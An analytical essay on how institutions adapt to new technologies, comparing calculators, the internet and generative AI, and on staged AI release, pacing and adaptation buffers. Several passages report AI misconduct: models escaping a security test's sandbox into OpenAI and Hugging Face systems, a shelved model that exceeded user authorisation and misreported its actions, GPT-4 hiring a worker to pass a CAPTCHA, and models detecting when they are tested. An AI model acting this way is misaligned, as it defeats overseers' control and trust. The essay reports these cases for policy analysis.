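The most likely error is the assumption that every class will eventually use graphing calculators. In 2000, teachers of 20% of these classes said they did not need them. If adoption has a ceiling of 80%, the odds become the share of classes using calculators divided by the share that will adopt them later. The odds were 40 ÷ 40 = 1 in 1993 and 77 ÷ 3 = 25.7 in 2000, so k doubles to 0.46. Adoption then takes about 9.5 years to rise from 10% to 90% of the ceiling, half the original estimate. With a ceiling of 90%, it takes about 15 years.

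Nobody can be sure where the ceiling is, because people change their minds about what they need. In 1993, teachers of 81% of maths classes in grades 1 to 4 told Horizon Research that they had no need for a CD-ROM player. By 2000, 53% of such classes were using one. The formula also can't predict that people will give up a tool, as they later did with CD-ROMs.

The AI estimate depends on a doubtful starting point. Principals probably undercounted AI use in June 2023, and if the true share of schools using it was 40%, the rise took 3.4 years rather than 2.5. The pace is slower still if we count individual teachers. RAND found that 53% of core-subject teachers used AI in spring 2025, up more than 25 points in a year, which works out to about four years. Reasonable estimates are 2.5 to 4 years for AI, about six for the internet and perhaps ten for graphing calculators in high schools.

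All these figures count who uses a tool, however little they use it. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies don't follow a logistic curve when researchers measure how intensively people use them. School computers fit this finding. From 2001 to 2005, the share of school rooms with internet access rose only from 87% to 94%, so adoption was nearly complete. Over the same period, the number of instructional computers with internet access still rose by 44%, from 8.5 million to 12.2 million.

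### The four lags side by side

The logistic curve applies only to the use lag. There are no yearly percentages for the other lags, so they have to be estimated from dated events such as exam rules and published trials. The table gives each of these lags as a range, counting from 1976 for calculators, 1994 for the internet and November 2022 for generative AI.

| Lag | Pocket calculators | Internet in schools | Generative AI |
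|---|---|---|---|
| Use | 6–14 years in American lessons | 1–5 years | 1–2½ years for occasional use |
| Rule | 2 years (most English exam boards) to 18 (SAT), with later reversals | 7 years (federal law on filters) | Unfinished after 4 years |
| Practice | More than 20 years, with no clear end | About 20 years for some teachers, unfinished for many | Unfinished after 4 years |
| Evidence on a few months' use | 8–10 years | 8–12 years for access, 23–25 for lessons on judging websites | First trial in under 2 years, but no dependable answer after 4 |
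| Evidence on years of use | Unfinished after more than 30 years | Unfinished | Unfinished after 4 years |

The ranges depend on what counts as the end of a lag. Half of American schools were online by 1995, but it took until 1998 for half of instructional rooms to be connected and until about 1999 for half of teachers to use computers or the internet in their teaching. The ranges also depend on the starting date. A third of schools already had internet access in 1994, so counting from then understates the internet's lags.

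The use lag has shrunk from roughly a decade to a couple of years. The table doesn't show the same trend for the other lags. Its last column can mislead, because generative AI is four years old and none of its lags can be longer than that yet. If American schools settle on lasting rules in 2032, the rule lag will be about as long as it was for calculators in many places.

Comparing the tools at the same age is fairer. In 1998, four years into the internet's spread, half of instructional rooms were online, but there was no federal rule on filtering and no good study of how access affected learning. In 1980, four years after calculators became cheap, England's exam boards still had no common policy and American boards mostly did not allow calculators, but Roberts could already review 34 studies. Generative AI is used far more widely than either was at this age. Written rules for it are spreading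 at an ordinary pace, and the largest American districts changed theirs within the past year. Research on AI has produced far more sound trials than internet research had by then. It is less clearly ahead of calculator research, and AI models change faster than calculators did.

The period in which people use a new tool without settled rules or good evidence has probably grown longer, mainly because they now start using it so early.

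### How long other technologies took

Schools may be unusually slow. A standard check is how long countries took to adopt new technologies in general. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Comin and Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. Fink and colleagues extended the approach to 31 technologies and found an average of 41 years.

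| Technology | Year of invention | Average years until countries adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Kidney transplants | 1954 | 14 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

These delays run from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country, and the researchers infer the arrival date from the shape of later growth. Most people in the country may get the technology long after that, so the delays don't measure the time to widespread use. The delays can also depend on which date researchers choose for the invention. Fink and colleagues give electric cars a delay of 37 years because they count from a prototype that General Motors built in 1973.

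Adoption delays have shortened, but less dramatically than the table suggests. The paper's abstract puts the delay for technologies since 2000 at 15 years, but the paper estimates 7 years for 3G and 2 for 4G, the only two technologies in that group. Delays for recent inventions look short partly because the data end in 2023, so they can't include a country that will take 20 years to adopt a network launched in 2009. The researchers had usable 4G estimates for only 32 of their 139 countries. Their steep post-1990 trend also depends on three generations of mobile network, for which they measured how many people the signal covers, and coverage can grow without anyone changing how they work.

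Fink and colleagues found a pattern like the one in schools when they studied how heavily countries use new technologies. Over two centuries, countries came to adopt new inventions much sooner, by about 1.1% for each later year of invention, but they did not use them much more intensively, except for mobile networks. Developing countries used the average technology only about half as intensively as rich ones, and for inventions before 1990 that gap was wider the newer the technology.

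The type of technology accounted for 58% of the variation in delays on its own, and the country for 28%. This suggests considering what people must do to use a tool before considering what kind of institution they work in.

### What happened in factories

Factories had to do a lot to use electric power. Edison began selling electricity in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery the next year. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how older factories worked. A single steam engine or water wheel turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day even when few machines were running, and a breakdown could stop work in the whole building.

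Factory owners first used electric motors to turn the old shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, motors stood in the basement near the steam engines they had replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms. Engineers then grouped machines around short shafts, each with its own motor, and eventually gave many machines their own motors, though some older plants kept their shafts until the 1960s. Electricity had overtaken steam by 1920. By 1929, 45 years after its first use in a factory, it supplied about 78% of the power for driving machinery. Output per hour of work grew by 1.3% a year before 1919 and by 3.1% a year afterwards.

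A teacher who gets a chatbot to write last year's worksheet is at the Taftville stage. The comparison doesn't extend to the 45 years, though, because much of that time had nothing to do with redesigning factories. In the 1890s, large plants could often run their own steam engines for less than it cost to buy electricity, if they could buy it at all. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of North Carolina from 1905 to 1926, found that manufacturers who electrified became more productive, and traced delays to the slow development of transmission lines and financial markets. Adopting a chatbot doesn't require a new power line or a bank loan. Factories are therefore better evidence about the order in which adaptation happens than about how long it takes with software.

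### Hospitals and power companies

Medical tools face a delay before use that tools in schools mostly do not. Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems which match doctors' diagnostic accuracy in research often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and training before they are widely used. AI coding assistants, by contrast, became common among software developers within one to four years of release. Some experts expect such delays to shorten because organisations will move quickly once they see gains, while others think organisational and regulatory change takes years however good the technology is.

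The three to five years run until doctors start using the system and don't include the time the hospital takes to change how it works. *The partial adoption trap* (2026) describes how tools that help an individual clinician with one task have multiplied while attempts to reorganise care have stalled. Its main example is the AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and writes the notes. A doctor benefits from a scribe immediately, but a clinic can redesign its appointments only once enough doctors use one, and doctors may hold back if they doubt that managers will share the time saved with them. The paper models this as a game between clinicians and shows how a team can get stuck with partial use because it has become the norm.

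Better technology does not necessarily fix slow adoption. Campos and Singleton assume that integration becomes more valuable to a school as AI improves, but *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care* (2026) models providers for whom it can become less valuable. These providers earn money from reviewing individual cases, and AI makes some reviews unnecessary. While the AI is weak, it saves providers more than they lose in income, so they use it more than is good for patients. Past a certain point, each improvement costs them more in lost reviews than it saves, and adoption falls further behind what would be best for patients. The model is theoretical, but it suggests that a hospital able to change might still be behind in ten years because of how it is paid.

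Regulated industries also have fixed calendars. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) draws on interviews with critical infrastructure workers. One said a company that plans five years ahead is "not nimble enough" to use new technology. Another described a four-year regulatory cycle in which a company can miss its chance to invest if it doesn't plan early. Meanwhile, staff paid for their own AI subscriptions, and one interviewee expected to end these when the company bought an official tool.

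These accounts suggest that schools are fairly typical in that staff adopt a cheap, useful tool on their own and the institution takes years to catch up. The delay varies with how much approval, money and reorganisation is needed, so a figure from schools can't be applied directly to a hospital or a power company.

### Why some software updates take three weeks

Some adaptation takes only weeks. In 2009 the security researcher Stefan Frei and Thomas Duebendorfer of Google used Google's server logs to measure how quickly people moved to new browser versions. *New Browser Security Paper* (Frei, 2009) reported that 97% of Chrome users had the latest version within 21 days of its release, compared with 85% of Firefox users. SC Media's *Chrome most updated browser* gave figures of 53% for Safari and 24% for Opera, and attributed Chrome's lead to silent updates that users could not switch off.

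Chrome users did nothing, because one company wrote, tested and installed the fix for everyone. Engineers could check directly whether it closed the hole, without waiting for a trial. The browser worked the same way afterward, so users had no practices to change. The use lag was three weeks and the practice lag was close to zero.

Even Google, the fastest updater in the study, gives organisations time to adjust when an update might change how people work. According to Chromium's *Chrome Security Update FAQ*, changes that could cause compatibility problems come with a temporary setting that lets organisations keep the old behaviour for several more versions.

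Organisations that install fixes themselves take much longer. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median time to fix of 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to be using and 107 days for other flaws. The company has to learn which of its machines are affected, make sure the fix won't break anything and find a time to install it. The data cover the two years before February 2026, so current figures may differ.

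AI is also putting pressure on patching. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was already changing how quickly people discover and exploit flaws. Microsoft broke its own record for the number of fixes in three consecutive monthly releases. Poireault reports an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that models anyone can download are four to seven months behind the best ones in cyber ability, down from six to ten. At the median, an organisation can patch a single known flaw in that time, but half of the flaws take longer than the median and new ones keep coming.

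Adaptation is therefore quick when one party can make the change for everyone, users can carry on as before, and it is easy to tell whether it worked. Schools adapting to chatbots have none of these advantages. Each teacher has to redesign lessons, the old homework no longer works, and finding out whether the new homework is better takes a trial.

### An estimate for schools

The table gives estimates for generative AI in American schools, counting from November 2022. They are judgements based on a small number of cases.

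| Lag | Estimate | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Already over, at 1–2½ years | Surveys of principals and teachers |
| A rule that lasts | 5–10 years | 7 years for internet filters, and AI rules still changing after 4 |
| Lessons reorganised in most schools | 10–20 years | Calculators and the internet both took at least this long |
| Evidence on a few months' use | 5–10 years | 8–12 years for earlier tools, with faster research this time |
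| Evidence on years of use | More than 10 years | No tool so far has a good answer |

Schools would then have a stable rule and usable evidence about short-term effects between 2027 and 2032, and most would finish reorganising their lessons between 2032 and 2042. Reich's guess that people will know a lot about AI in education by 2035 falls in the middle of the overall range, but he draws on some of the same history, so his guess is not independent support.

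The practice lag is the most uncertain. It could be much shorter if exam boards force schools to adapt, as the College Board did in AP calculus only ten years after graphing calculators went on sale. Adaptation could also never finish, because every new model undoes part of the last round of changes. Some schools will decide to keep AI out of most lessons, which may look like delay in a survey. If most American schools have the same AI rule in 2029 as in 2027, and have changed what they set for homework, the estimate is too long.

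The range needs adjusting for other institutions. Software teams should adapt much faster than schools, since programmers can test a change in minutes and took up coding assistants within a few years. Hospitals probably need three to five years longer than schools to get started, because of approval and training, and may then stop at partial use. Electricity and water companies could need an extra one or two planning and regulatory cycles of four or five years each. Evidence from three tools in one country's schools can't settle these estimates. Still, reorganising ordinary work in under five years would be unusual in every case here except those where users had almost nothing to change.

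### What AI help could speed up

Calculators and the internet did little to help institutions adapt to them, but AI can do some of that work. It can draft a policy, rewrite a year's worksheets, check software for flaws or sort through research papers, as Walker and colleagues had it do for the Stanford review. This should shorten any step that is slow because staff lack time.

Steps that AI doesn't speed up limit how much it can shorten adaptation. Suppose a school needs five years to adapt. It spends two years writing rules and materials in spare hours, and three years trying the new lessons with successive year groups, consulting parents and waiting for exam results. If AI makes the writing ten times as fast, those two years become about ten weeks, but the total falls only to 3.2 years. Making the writing a thousand times as fast would save only about ten more weeks.

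Saving time this way may also lower quality. The Turkish teachers who used a GPT-4o assistant barely revised its materials, and their pupils' motivation fell. A school could use such an assistant to rewrite every assignment in a month without getting any better at telling whether pupils were learning.

AI help looks most promising in software security, because a program can test whether a fix works. But the median of 87 days includes finding the affected machines and waiting for a safe moment to install the fix. An AI agent could take over those steps only if managers trusted it with their systems, while attackers can use the same models without permission.

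Trials of AI in schools could become cheaper to design, mark and analyse, which would reduce the delay in getting evidence on the effects of a few months' use. Studies of long-term effects would still have to wait for pupils to grow up. For example, a study of whether children who use chatbots from the age of six write worse at 16 takes ten years, even if the analysis is quick.

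## How AI systems are released in stages

AI developers can choose when and in what form to release a new model, although nobody can shorten a study that follows six-year-olds until they grow up. Developers can limit who has access, which functions are on, how much each customer may use, and whether outsiders can download the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). They can also choose how long to wait between steps.

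| What the developer limits | What it learns by loosening the limit slowly | What outsiders can prepare | Can it go back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has access | Faults and misuse among a few known users | Defences, if they are among the first users | Yes, though early users keep what they made |
| Which functions are on | Whether each new power, such as web access, causes trouble | Rules for a function before most people have it | Yes, though customers may have built products on it |
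| How much each customer may use | What people use the model for, before they do it on a large scale | Little, because the ability is already public | Yes, at any time |
| Whether weights are public | How people modify the model, but little about who they are | Their own tests and tools, on a model they can inspect | No |
| Time between steps | Whatever comes to light during the wait | Whatever they can finish during the wait | It can extend a wait, but not recover a short one |

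The first outsiders to use a model are often red-teamers, who act as attackers to find its weaknesses. Before OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, its red team found that the model would hire an unwitting worker online to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots off websites. According to Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little*, OpenAI fixed this and other problems before the release. Aviv Ovadya, a member of the team, thought such testing left out the effects on society. He proposed "violet teaming", in which experts from fields such as education and journalism would get a model early and work with developers on ways to protect their institutions. Teachers might, for example, have spent a few months finding out which homework GPT-4 could do.

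Developers can also release a model with some of its abilities blocked. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Developers can also add functions later. For example, OpenAI gave GPT-4 access to other software and the internet through plug-ins shortly after its launch.

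A company that runs a model on its own computers can tighten the limits on its use after loosening them. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, stopped offering free trials in 2023 to reduce the spread of fakes after a user circulated convincing pictures of Donald Trump being arrested, but it could not recall the pictures. Model weights are even harder to control. Meta planned to share a language model's weights only with approved researchers that year, but someone posted them on the message board 4chan, and people were soon running the model on a laptop.

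### GPT-2 in 2019

The best-known early example of a staged release is GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text in the same style. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but at first published only the smallest of four versions, because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce spam and abuse. It released the others in order of size over the next nine months, ending with the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (weights). OpenAI could not reverse any of these steps because each one made weights public.

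| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the version released |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

Between steps, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse, tested whether software could detect GPT-2's writing, and talked to other groups building similar models. It also gave the larger versions early to researchers at four institutions. The August update, *GPT-2: 6-Month Follow-Up*, described a Cornell study in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremist groups could retrain the model to write propaganda.

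OpenAI still released the full model in November, explaining in *GPT-2: 1.5B Release* that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The last step also seemed to add little risk, because readers in a Cornell study gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public. The 355-million-parameter version had scored 6.07. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but the company did not consider that good enough to rely on alone.

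The lack of visible misuse was weak evidence. A spammer using GPT-2 would have had no reason to admit it, and nobody was checking most of the text on the internet. The credibility scores were better evidence because they compared the versions directly. But they measured only how believable the text was, and a larger model might also have been easier to retrain for a particular purpose.

OpenAI also had less control over the schedule than it seemed. In August, two researchers from Brown University trained their own copy of the full model, using computing that cost about $50,000, and published it. Anyone could therefore get a model of that size six months after OpenAI's announcement and three months before OpenAI released its own.

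### Release decisions in 2026

Developers now more often give access in stages to models they keep on their own computers. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October 2026 and first gave it to some cyber defenders, who protect computer systems from attack. With its guardrails off, Carbon scored 88.2% on a test of finding real software flaws and 54.8% on a test of judging whether attackers could exploit a flaw. Google had a clear reason to start with defenders, because the skills that help them find and fix flaws can also help attackers break in.

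*Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google planned to add more trusted partners gradually, collect feedback and improve the safeguards before releasing Gemini 4 Carbon more widely. The wider release came on 10 November, 13 days after the announcement. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that this release covered paying developers, businesses and subscribers to a plan that starts at $100 a month. Subscribers who use Carbon in Google's search engine have a daily limit, and Google gave no date for adding Carbon to cheaper plans.

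Thirteen days is enough for defenders to look for flaws in their own software, since Google says Carbon can work on bugs for days at a time, but it is much less than the roughly three months organisations typically take to fix one. Google was also releasing models quickly. Constantin (2026) notes in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* that Carbon arrived two weeks after its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, reached paying users.

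Governments can also influence the order of release. At the Trump administration's request, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners in June 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). An executive order had already asked some AI companies to voluntarily submit new models for review.

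OpenAI also stages what happens before a release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes three stages:

- In research, OpenAI keeps the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to stop it reaching other systems.
- When staff start using the model, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and watches it closely.
- When customers get it, OpenAI adds protections against misuse on a large scale.

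A model needs a review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. The early stages matter because a model can do harm before any customer has it, and a careful public release would not prevent that harm. In the summer, for example, OpenAI's models broke out of the controls around an internal security test and got into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

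OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) therefore proposes an earlier check, in which a company would prepare structured safety documents before continuing certain large training runs. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that industries such as aviation use to show a system is safe. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and says AI may not reach the same rigour, because each new level of ability brings behaviour nobody predicted.

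OpenAI decides for itself whether a model meets its safety standards. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model with "High" ability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a "Critical" model also needs safeguards during development. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In August 2026 OpenAI said that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the company considered its original framework, written mostly in 2023, obsolete for models that could hack on their own. GPT-6 Astra went on sale the next month.

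OpenAI had planned to release its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, which measured whether it kept to what users had authorised and whether it truthfully reported what it had done. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

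This decision shows that OpenAI's checks can stop a commercially important model, at least when the model is worse than one already on sale. It was a judgement about the model's behaviour, and OpenAI did not claim that schools, companies or governments needed more time. Outsiders had few ways to check that judgement, but OpenAI has since begun giving some of them access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes a pilot in which four research organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, examine OpenAI's models and safeguards on site, talk to employees and publish findings after an agreed delay.

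### Iterative deployment

OpenAI's general release policy is iterative deployment, releasing systems early and often so that the company and society can learn from each one before a more powerful one arrives. Sam Altman argued in his 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond* that a gradual transition would give people and institutions time to understand AI, adjust the economy and write regulations.

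OpenAI explained why it changed its GPT-2 approach in *How We Think About Safety and Alignment* (2025). It had expected AI to reach human-level ability in one sudden jump, and thought the only way to practise for that moment was to treat weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need, as it had with GPT-2. It later came to expect a long series of gradually better systems, in which people learn how to make the next one safe by using the current one.

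A developer can hold a model back until tests are complete or people are better prepared. In iterative deployment, the stages are successive models, so each one can go to everyone at once. A developer can also combine the two, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. It finished training the model in August 2022 and spent the next seven months testing and adjusting it. During that time it released ChatGPT, which ran on a weaker model, so millions of people had tried a chatbot before GPT-4 came out.

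A policy of small steps in ability can still produce an abrupt release for the public. ChatGPT was a fairly small step in ability, because developers could already pay to use similar models. But within two months it had brought those abilities to a mass public, and schools had to deal with the users.

For an institution that responds slowly, frequent small releases also add up to one large change. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, later the same month (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). A school that revises its AI rules each July has to deal with a year of releases at once, however many there were.

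Iterative deployment also suits a company that earns money from each release, which is a reason to check whether people adjust between steps. But the policy has an advantage over secrecy. Teachers learned more about chatbots from a few weeks of their pupils using ChatGPT than they could have learned from a description.

### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University and a former OpenAI board member, has made the best-known argument for using the time before an AI ability spreads. Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* responds to people who want to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands indefinitely, much as governments try to do with nuclear weapons. She agrees that AI may soon help terrorists attack power grids or make viruses, but thinks their solution would fail.

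Toner's argument depends on two costs. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, so governments can keep track of the few companies that can afford it. But the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly after somebody first reaches it. If a model that can help a novice make smallpox needs a giant data centre this year, a much smaller computer may be enough a few years later. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could guard the enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch anybody with a large enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

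Toner wants society to treat the gap between the best models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which people know what is coming and can build defences. Governments could warn the companies that run power and water systems and help them improve their security. Software makers could use the best models to find flaws before attackers have similar models. To defend against biological attacks, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and pay for broad-spectrum antiviral drugs. Toner says she is not an expert in either field and offers these only as examples.

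Toner says there are two ways to lengthen a buffer. Developers can delay when a capability becomes widely available, for example by waiting months or years before publishing weights. Researchers can also forecast dangerous capabilities earlier, so that people start preparing before any model has them. A buffer in her sense can therefore begin before the adaptation window, which starts only when a capability first appears.

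Defenders may still need a buffer even if they always have better models than attackers. Toner accepts that better models will help in some cases, but treats them as only one part of preparing. A better model can design a vaccine, but people still have to test, make and distribute it.

Her argument covers misuse by people but not the risk of AI systems escaping human control, because people have long experience with dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than they are. She also expects buffers to fail if AI advances so quickly that several new threats arrive together.

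OpenAI made a similar argument in 2026, but about the present. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a short period in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last. OpenAI wants governments to use this time to fix problems such as insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance, which the company admits have persisted for decades. OpenAI sells the tools that defenders would use, but the UK AI Security Institute's estimate that downloadable models are catching up in hacking supports the company's view that the time is limited.

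### How long the window lasts

The length of the adaptation window depends on what counts as cheap, general availability. One measure is price. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the time for the cost to fall by any factor is:

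months = 12 × ln(factor) ÷ ln(13)

If a new model can do a task for $200 and most people can afford the task at $2, the cost has to fall 100-fold. If costs fall 13-fold a year, this takes about 22 months (ln 100 / ln 13 ≈ 1.8 years). A task that starts at $20 reaches $2 in about 11 months.

Prices can fall much faster than the average rate. In Epoch's example, the price of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. At the average rate, that 750-fold fall would take 31 months. A benchmark score is only a rough guide to whether a model can do a real job, such as breaking into a company's network.

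Another measure is how long it takes before people can download an equally capable model and run it without the developer's safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute puts that delay at four to seven months for cyber ability. The downloadable models may still need expensive hardware. Toner wrote in 2025 that the move from needing a world-class computing cluster to running on a good gaming computer often takes only a couple of years.

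| What becomes possible | Time after the first limited release | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Any paying developer can use it, with safeguards | 13 days | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Anyone with suitable hardware can download an equivalent | 4–7 months | UK AI Security Institute, for cyber ability |
| The cost of a task falls 10-fold | 11 months | Epoch AI's average rate |
| The cost of a task falls 100-fold | 22 months | Epoch AI's average rate |
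| It runs on a good gaming computer | About 2 years | Toner's rough figure |

Most abilities will probably take six months to two years to spread. Hacking will probably take about six months or less, because a criminal group can rent hardware and does not need the ability to be cheap for everyone. Abilities that need a lot of computing for each task should take longer. The developer's own staged release accounts for little of this time. Google's 13 days are a small part of even the shortest estimate, and most of the rest is the time other developers need to catch up.

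Several things could shorten this window. Weights can leak, as Meta's did. Rivals can copy a model once they know it is possible, as the Brown researchers did with GPT-2. Toner also worries that somebody will find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation better at hacking, which could close the window without a new release. That has become more plausible because, according to Bengio and colleagues, improvements increasingly come from methods applied after a model's initial training.

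Outsiders get no warning if a developer misses a dangerous ability in its tests and discovers it only after customers have the model. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognise when they are being tested, so dangerous abilities may go unnoticed before release.

Developers could describe what their unreleased models can do, which would give institutions more warning without delaying any release. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 seven months before the public saw it, and could have told schools in that time which exams it passed. But rivals would also learn what to copy. The Brown researchers who copied GPT-2 began with little more than OpenAI's published account of it.

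## Whether slower or staged release helps institutions adapt

Staged release, as developers now practise it, gives institutions days or weeks to prepare. Some researchers and AI executives want to go further with pacing, which means slowing the development of more capable models. Whether either would help depends on how much time institutions need and what they would do with it.

### The argument for pacing

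In *AI Summer Harvest*, a short essay from 2023, Cleo Nardo compared AI companies to farmers, who gain nothing by sowing seeds faster than they can harvest the crop. Nardo's full argument has four premises:

1. An economy can absorb new technology only up to a certain rate, because prices, contracts and jobs take years to adjust.
2. Technology that arrives faster than this generally brings no extra benefit.
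3. It does bring extra harm, such as sudden unemployment, more fraud and, in the worst case, human extinction.
4. AI is advancing faster than the economy can absorb it.

If all four are true, developers should slow down. To support the fourth, Nardo guessed that society needed five to ten years to adjust to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. Students spend three to six years at university, for example, and people change jobs every five to ten. Microsoft released GPT-4 to the public in Bing about three months after ChatGPT came out. Nardo concluded that OpenAI could have held GPT-4 back until some time between 2028 and 2033 without society losing anything.

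The guess happens to match the 5 to 10 years that schools will probably need to settle on a lasting rule on AI. But the reasoning is loose, because how often people change jobs is a poor guide to how quickly they learn to do the same job with a new tool. No single limit applies to the whole economy, either. Chrome users moved to a new browser version in three weeks, while schools in England were still changing their rules on calculators after nearly forty years.

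The second premise is the weakest. A programmer can gain from a better model on the day it comes out, and so can a teacher who wants a worksheet. Only the benefits that need new lessons, procedures or training come late. Nardo's argument therefore works better for institutions than for the economy as a whole.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter asking developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to "give society a chance to adapt". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed the letter. One reason he gave in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* was that societies take time to adapt and governments take time to pass laws and build regulatory frameworks. He answered doubts about whether six months was enough by comparing AI to climate change,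 where every step that reduces future damage is worth taking.

That is a reason to try, but it doesn't show what institutions could finish in six months. A typical company could fix a known software flaw in that time, but California could not have passed SB 53, which took nine months even with an earlier bill to work from.

The worry that institutions adapt too slowly has since spread to the people who run AI companies. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Anthropic itself helps widen the gap between AI progress and institutions' ability to respond.

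### Adapting to tools that people can't use yet

OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment is based on the assumption that people adapt by using a tool. If so, a delay gives institutions more time but nothing new to practise on. Preparing early can also waste effort. A firm that spends a year building procedures around a weak model may have to scrap them when a better one comes out, while a firm that waited can start with the better one.

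The three years between the full release of GPT-2 and the release of ChatGPT are a rough test of whether extra time helps institutions adapt. Software could already write passable paragraphs, yet ChatGPT still caught New York City's schools off guard. But the earlier models took some technical skill to use, and few people were telling schools about them. The case suggests that time does little for institutions that don't know they should be preparing, though we can't tell from it what schools would have done with a clear warning.

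People could also keep using existing tools during a pause. If developers had stopped at GPT-4, teachers could have spent the pause learning what it was good for, which is what Nardo compares to a harvest. The need to learn by using tools is therefore a better argument against keeping them secret than against releasing them more slowly.

### A larger jump later

Another objection is that a pause leads to a bigger change later. Chips keep getting better and cheaper while developers wait, so when the pause ends they can train far more powerful models at once. AI researchers call this a hardware overhang. In the discussion that followed *AI Summer Harvest*, one critic warned that a freeze could increase the number of companies able to train strong AI from a handful to hundreds or thousands. The critic thought a long wait followed by a fast rise would be less safe than a short wait followed by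 a slow rise.

Nardo replied by proposing a speed limit instead of a freeze. The computing used in the largest training runs would grow by no more than 0.2 orders of magnitude (about 58%) a year, or a doubling every 18 months. By Nardo's calculation, GPT-4 would then have come out in March 2029 instead of March 2023. The critic thought something like this sounded sensible.

A speed limit reduces the overhang but does not remove it. As training methods improve, the limit would have to fall to keep the same pace.

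Staged release can also cause a sudden jump in capability if a developer holds back several improvements and then releases them together. Delaying every model by the same three months doesn't add a jump, because the gaps between models stay the same.

### Rivals and downloadable models

A developer that slows down alone may lose its lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a dilemma in which everyone may be safer if all developers slow down, but any company or country that does so alone risks defeat. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic argued in June 2026 that a pause by a single company would mainly change who leads.

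For institutions, the effect of a delay comes down to a simple rule:

time gained = the shorter of the developer's delay and the time until somebody else offers an equivalent

If a developer holds back a model that is good at hacking for 12 months, and somebody publishes an equally good downloadable model after six, institutions gain only six months, although the developer loses a year of sales. With a three-month delay, institutions would have gained all three months. This objection is therefore much weaker against short delays than long ones. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that downloadable models are four to seven months behind in cyber ability, which suggests that further delay stops helping after about that long, at least where the concern is people who want a model without safeguards.

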